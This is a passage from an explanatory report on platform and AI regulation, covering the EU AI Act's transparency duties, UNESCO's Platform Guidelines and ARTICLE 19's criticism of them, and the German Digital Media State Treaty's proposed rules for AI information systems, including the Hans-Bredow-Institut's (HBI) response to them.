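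Before using the system, the city would write down its likely benefits and risks. It might find, for example, that the software flags people with irregular incomes as suspicious. Outside experts would examine the data and the design, and benefit claimants would take part in the review. The city would then fix what it could, publish the assessment where appropriate and monitor the system in use. If the city rejected a claim, the claimant could ask for the record, discover that the system had counted a payment twice, and appeal.

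Under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, authorities could demand a system's logs but the claimant could not. The final Act goes further by requiring the city to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, notify the supervisory authority and put a summary in an EU database that is largely public. The city also has to tell the claimant that it is using AI and, on request, explain the system's role in the decision. These duties cover much of what Kettemann wanted from a register, but only for high-risk systems.

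The claimant still has no general right under the Act to see the logs. For most people a clear explanation is more useful than a technical record, but the city writes the explanation, and the claimant cannot check it against the log. Kettemann's proposal would make that check possible only if lawmakers settled what the record contains, how to protect trade secrets, and who counts as a "user", all of which he leaves open. In the EU's draft, "user" meant the city, not the person claiming the benefit.

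## Rules for platforms and AI information systems

In its AI ethics recommendation, UNESCO calls on states to make sure that companies respect free expression when software writes, removes or selects content. UNESCO's Platform Guidelines of November 2023 address the same problem, and the German states are now drafting binding rules on parts of it. Schulz has no documented role in the Guidelines, but he is the first-named author of the HBI's response to the German draft.

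### What the Platform Guidelines ask for

The Guidelines cover how platforms moderate content (what they remove or restrict) and curate it (what each user sees). UNESCO circulated a first draft in late 2022 under the name "model regulatory framework" and revised it over three rounds of consultation. It discussed the second version at a conference in Paris in February 2023 and planned to finish by mid-2023, but did not finish until the autumn.

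According to UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* (2023), the consultation received more than 10,000 comments from 134 countries. The foreword gives 134 as the number of countries represented at the Paris conference, so the figure may not apply to the comments.

States may restrict speech on platforms only under the three-part test in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The law must provide for the restriction, the restriction must serve one of the aims the treaty lists, and it must be necessary and proportionate. A law that let a minister order the removal of any "harmful" post would probably fail the first part, because users could not tell what it forbids. UNESCO also wants regulators to be independent, and civil society and researchers to help shape the rules.

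For companies there are five principles:

- check in advance how the service could harm human rights
- follow human rights standards in design, moderation and curation
- be transparent
- give users information and tools
- answer to the people affected

In the foreword, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, also demands moderators in all languages, including indigenous ones. The general approach is to examine a platform's systems and procedures rather than have a regulator rule on individual posts.

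The Guidelines have less legal weight than the AI ethics recommendation, which member states formally adopted. UNESCO developed the Guidelines through consultation and offers them as a "resource" for lawmakers, regulators, companies and campaigners. It calls them a living document and plans to review them periodically.

### ARTICLE 19's objections

The sharpest criticism came from ARTICLE 19 (2023), an international organisation that shares UNESCO's aim of defending free expression. Before the Paris conference, it urged UNESCO not to adopt the text. It doubted that UNESCO had a mandate to write soft law on platforms. It also feared that governments would use the text to justify repressive laws, since in many countries the regulator is not independent.

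For example, the second draft would have given regulators the power to summon any platform that failed to uphold its own policies. Company policies often ban legal speech, so a regulator enforcing them could suppress speech that the state itself is not allowed to ban. ARTICLE 19 also objected that the draft covered messaging apps, which might undermine the end-to-end encryption that Schulz and van Hoboken had defended for UNESCO in 2016.

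The organisation did see improvements over the first draft. UNESCO had put more emphasis on human rights, proposed giving users more control over recommendations, and advised states not to make platforms monitor everything. The table compares its remaining objections with the final text.

| Objection to the second draft | Final text | Did UNESCO meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The legal status is unclear | UNESCO offers the Guidelines as a resource | Mostly |
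| Misinformation appears alongside illegal content | The stated aim covers only content that human rights law lets states restrict | Partly: the foreword still speaks of combating misinformation |
| Competition and data protection are missing | Both appear among the related fields of law to consider | Partly |
| UNESCO has no mandate | UNESCO cites its constitution and its 2005 guidelines on broadcasting | No, but the weaker legal status makes this matter less |
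| Repressive governments could misuse the text | All rules must meet human rights standards | Only on paper |

The last objection is the most serious, and better drafting can't fully answer it. A government can quote the passages on regulation and ignore the conditions, because nobody enforces them. Local campaigners can quote the conditions back at the government, but this helps least in the countries ARTICLE 19 was worried about.

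### Schulz's work on platform rules

No direct contribution to the Guidelines by Schulz, the HBI or the Expert Committee is documented. When the HBI looked back in November 2026 on Schulz's years as committee chair, it mentioned other subjects but not the Guidelines. The 10,000 comments could include a submission from Hamburg. The Chair's Delhi summer school on platform governance took place a month after the Paris conference, but the shared subject is not evidence that the Chair contributed to the Guidelines.

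His best-documented international work on platforms was for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In 2016 and 2017 he chaired its expert committee on internet intermediaries, services such as search engines and social networks that connect users with other people's content. The committee drafted a recommendation that the member governments adopted in March 2018. Under it, a state that wants an intermediary to restrict content should first obtain an order from a court or another independent authority, and it should not impose a general duty to monitor users. Companies should explain their rules and offer effective ways to complain.

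UNESCO's 2023 text resembles this one in several respects, including the division between duties of states and responsibilities of companies. The committee's ideas may have influenced it, but the resemblance is weak evidence of that because the same ideas were common among human rights lawyers by then.

Germany was meanwhile trying a stricter approach. Under the Network Enforcement Act of 2017, large social networks had to delete manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Systematic failures could bring fines of up to 50 million euros. The government argued that the networks were leaving up too many criminal posts that users had reported. Critics replied that companies would remove lawful posts as well, because the law punished them only for deleting too little.

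Under Schulz's chairmanship, the Expert Committee discussed the introduction of the act, but the HBI does not report the committee's conclusions. The German internet assessment he led with Kettemann, which was highly critical of the act, is a better guide to his view. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the act.

### The European Media Freedom Act

At Schulz's last meeting as committee chair, on 19 November 2026, the members discussed two newer sets of rules. As an EU regulation, the European Media Freedom Act applies directly in every member state, and most of its provisions have applied since 8 August 2025. It protects editorial independence and journalists' sources, restricts the use of spyware against reporters, and requires media companies to disclose who owns them. Very large platforms generally have to warn a recognised media outlet before restricting its content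 and give it time to respond.

Schulz told the HBI that the act's aim was very important but its practical reach was currently limited. He therefore thought it all the more important to find out what the act could achieve. The institute's report of the meeting does not give his reasons.

One likely reason is that Germany has not finished the national rules that go with the act. These rules are in part one of the Digital Media State Treaty, with which the German states want to update their media law. According to a paper from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city-state's parliament, part one mainly settles which duties the state media authorities will supervise under the Media Freedom Act and two other EU laws. It also sets legal limits on the authorities' use of KIVI, an AI tool for supervision.

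The heads of the state governments agreed on part one in June 2026 and plan to sign it by January 2027. DGKorff's law-firm blog post *Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag* (2026) gives 1 August 2027 as the planned starting date, provided that all the states ratify it. That would be almost two years after most of the EU act took effect. Reform of media concentration law, which the EU act also touches, will come even later. The states left it out of part one, as the Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) shows.

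### Part two of the Digital Media State Treaty

Part two is much more ambitious. The Rundfunkkommission, the body in which the states coordinate media policy, adopted the key points for it on 22 October 2025. *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty* (Meese, 2025) lists the aims as stronger funding for journalism, free spaces for communication, effective supervision, economic growth and diversity of opinion. In September 2026 the commission decided to open a draft to public consultation, which closed on 13 November.

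The draft would require platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Google Discover to regularly show users "public value" journalism in their personal feeds, according to *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), an article in Menschen Machen Medien, the media magazine of the trade union ver.di. This is meant to stop recommendation software from pushing journalism out of sight. But somebody has to decide which outlets qualify, and that decision would affect what millions of people see, so the supervisors' independence is especially important.

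The states also want to replace media concentration rules that centre on television. Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026) describes a system that would cover television, radio, the press, online media, platforms and AI providers. The law would presume that a company has dominant power over opinion if its German revenue from advertising and distribution exceeds a provisional threshold of four billion euros. The company could try to rebut the presumption, or reduce the revenue counted by contributing to diversity. For example, giving a slot in a television schedule to an outside programme provider would halve the revenue counted.

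Revenue is an especially poor measure of an AI provider's power over opinion. A free chatbot could become a main source of news for millions of Germans while earning very little from advertising or subscriptions there. Georgios Gounalakis, who chairs the current commission on media concentration, argues more broadly that revenue alone does not show power over opinion. He wants regulators to consider other factors too, such as how a service reaches its audience, and to act before one company becomes dominant.

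Gounalakis also opposes the plan to replace his commission with an advisory council. Half of the commission's twelve members are outside experts. Under the plan, the directors of the state media authorities, or small decision chambers, would make the final decisions. Gounalakis argues that this would destroy a proven structure without speeding anything up. The media lawyer Jörg Frederik Ferreau disagrees that it would weaken independence, since the heads of the state governments currently appoint the experts, while bodies independent of the state elect the directors. Ferreau has the stronger argument on independence from government, but the loss of expertise could make it harder for the authorities to judge AI companies for the first time.

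### Why the states want to regulate AI information systems

AI information systems are AI services that supply information to the public. The current 2020 treaty covers search engines and social networks, but its rules are designed for services that select and display other people's journalism. A chatbot generates a new text from several articles, so it is not quite an intermediary or a publisher.

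The limits of such a category are hard to define. *KI im Mediensektor* (2026), published by the state media authority Landesmedienanstalt Saarland, describes how chatbots and search engines are merging. Google and Bing put AI answers into their search pages, while people use ChatGPT and Perplexity like search engines. A definition based on product type would soon be out of date, but one that covered every AI service able to answer a factual question might include a shop's customer assistant. The same chatbot may also draft a birthday speech and explain an election result, and only the second task has much to do with media law.

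Germany's constitution leaves media law largely to the states, and the Federal Constitutional Court requires them to maintain a media order that secures diversity. The states argue that they may therefore regulate generative AI to the extent that it can produce media content and influence what people find out. The Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the office of the state premier whose government chairs the Rundfunkkommission, made this argument in a comment on the EU's AI Act. The argument is convincing for AI answers about politics and current events, but it does not give the states a general power over AI.

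The government of North Rhine-Westphalia treats the copyright dispute as a separate issue. It wants the EU and the federal parliament to make it easier for publishers and broadcasters to enforce their rights when AI companies use their work. Part two would deal with AI services as media that influence opinion. Both issues matter to a newspaper because an AI company may train a model on its articles and then answer questions so fully that readers no longer visit the newspaper's website.

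The Rundfunkkommission's *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025) lists possible duties for AI services, including links to sources, plausibility checks and responsibility for the output. Officials put these options forward for further discussion, so they indicate the states' thinking at the time, but the exact obligations in the 2026 draft may differ.

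### The HBI's response

Five HBI researchers wrote the institute's statement on the draft, *Stellungnahme zum Digitalen Medien-Staatsvertrag Teil 2* (Schulz, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026). One of them is Kettemann, who wrote the study on the AI ethics recommendation. The institute, not the Chair, published the statement. The Expert Committee discussed the subject six days after the consultation closed, so that meeting could not have shaped the submission.

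The institute's summary describes many of the draft's aims as welcome but identifies considerable problems in how the states want to achieve them, including in the rules for AI information systems. Schulz gave a general reason at the November meeting, saying that anyone who wants to regulate these systems has to know how they work and how people deal with them. Without this "sociotechnical knowledge", he said, lawmakers write rules that miss their target.

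Suppose, for example, that someone asks a chatbot whether the city council has approved a new tram line. The chatbot finds a local newspaper's report that the council has sent the plan to a committee, along with an older article in which the mayor predicts approval. It mixes the two up and answers that the council has approved the line.

A duty to link to sources would help readers who open the newspaper's report and notice that it contradicts the AI's answer. If most people read only the answer, the link will correct very few mistakes and bring the newspaper few visitors. Lawmakers can't tell from the software whether most people do this, because it depends on human behaviour.

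A plausibility check depends more on the technology. A second program could compare the answer with the two articles and might well catch this error, but it would not catch a mistake in the newspaper's own report. If the states made the check too strict, the provider might stop answering questions about local politics, which would be a loss for users in places with little local journalism.

Making the provider responsible for a chatbot's answers gives it the strongest reason to improve the system. But unlike a newspaper, which prints one text that everybody can check, a chatbot may give one person a wrong answer and the next a correct one. A regulator who punished single errors would largely be punishing the ones someone happened to find. It would make more sense to test the system on many questions and measure how often it gets them wrong, much as UNESCO's Guidelines focus on a platform's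 procedures rather than individual posts. Someone harmed by a particular false answer, such as a councillor wrongly accused of corruption, would still need a way to get it corrected.

Schulz's demand for knowledge is sound, but it could become an excuse for delay, because AI products change every few months and lawmakers will never understand them completely. The states could start with a few duties, give researchers access to data on errors and user behaviour, and set a date to review the rules. Institutes like the HBI would themselves benefit from such access, but without it, people outside the companies probably could not find out whether the duties work.

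EU law is a further obstacle. Google, Meta and TikTok challenged an Austrian law, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state may not impose general duties on online services based in another member state. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the German states would have to find a way around this ruling or persuade the EU to act. Otherwise, the rules might bind mainly smaller German providers.

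### How industry reacted

Industry associations have publicly supported at least the need for reform. A week after the consultation closed, Bernhard Rohleder, managing director of the German digital industry association Bitkom, said that adapting the treaty to the digital media world was overdue (Bitkom, 2026). BVDW, another digital business association, had earlier welcomed the key points as an important impetus in its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten des Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrags (Teil 2)* (2026).

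A company could make these statements and still object strongly to particular duties, and companies that agree a new law is needed may want very different laws. The private broadcasters' association, VAUNET (2026), welcomed what it knew of the plans in September. Its members stand to gain if platforms must give journalism more prominence, whereas an AI provider would bear costs under the same treaty.

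The HBI approves of the aims but has doubts about the means, and the states can still act on such doubts. They have yet to settle the revenue threshold, for example, and all sixteen must agree to part two before it can become law.
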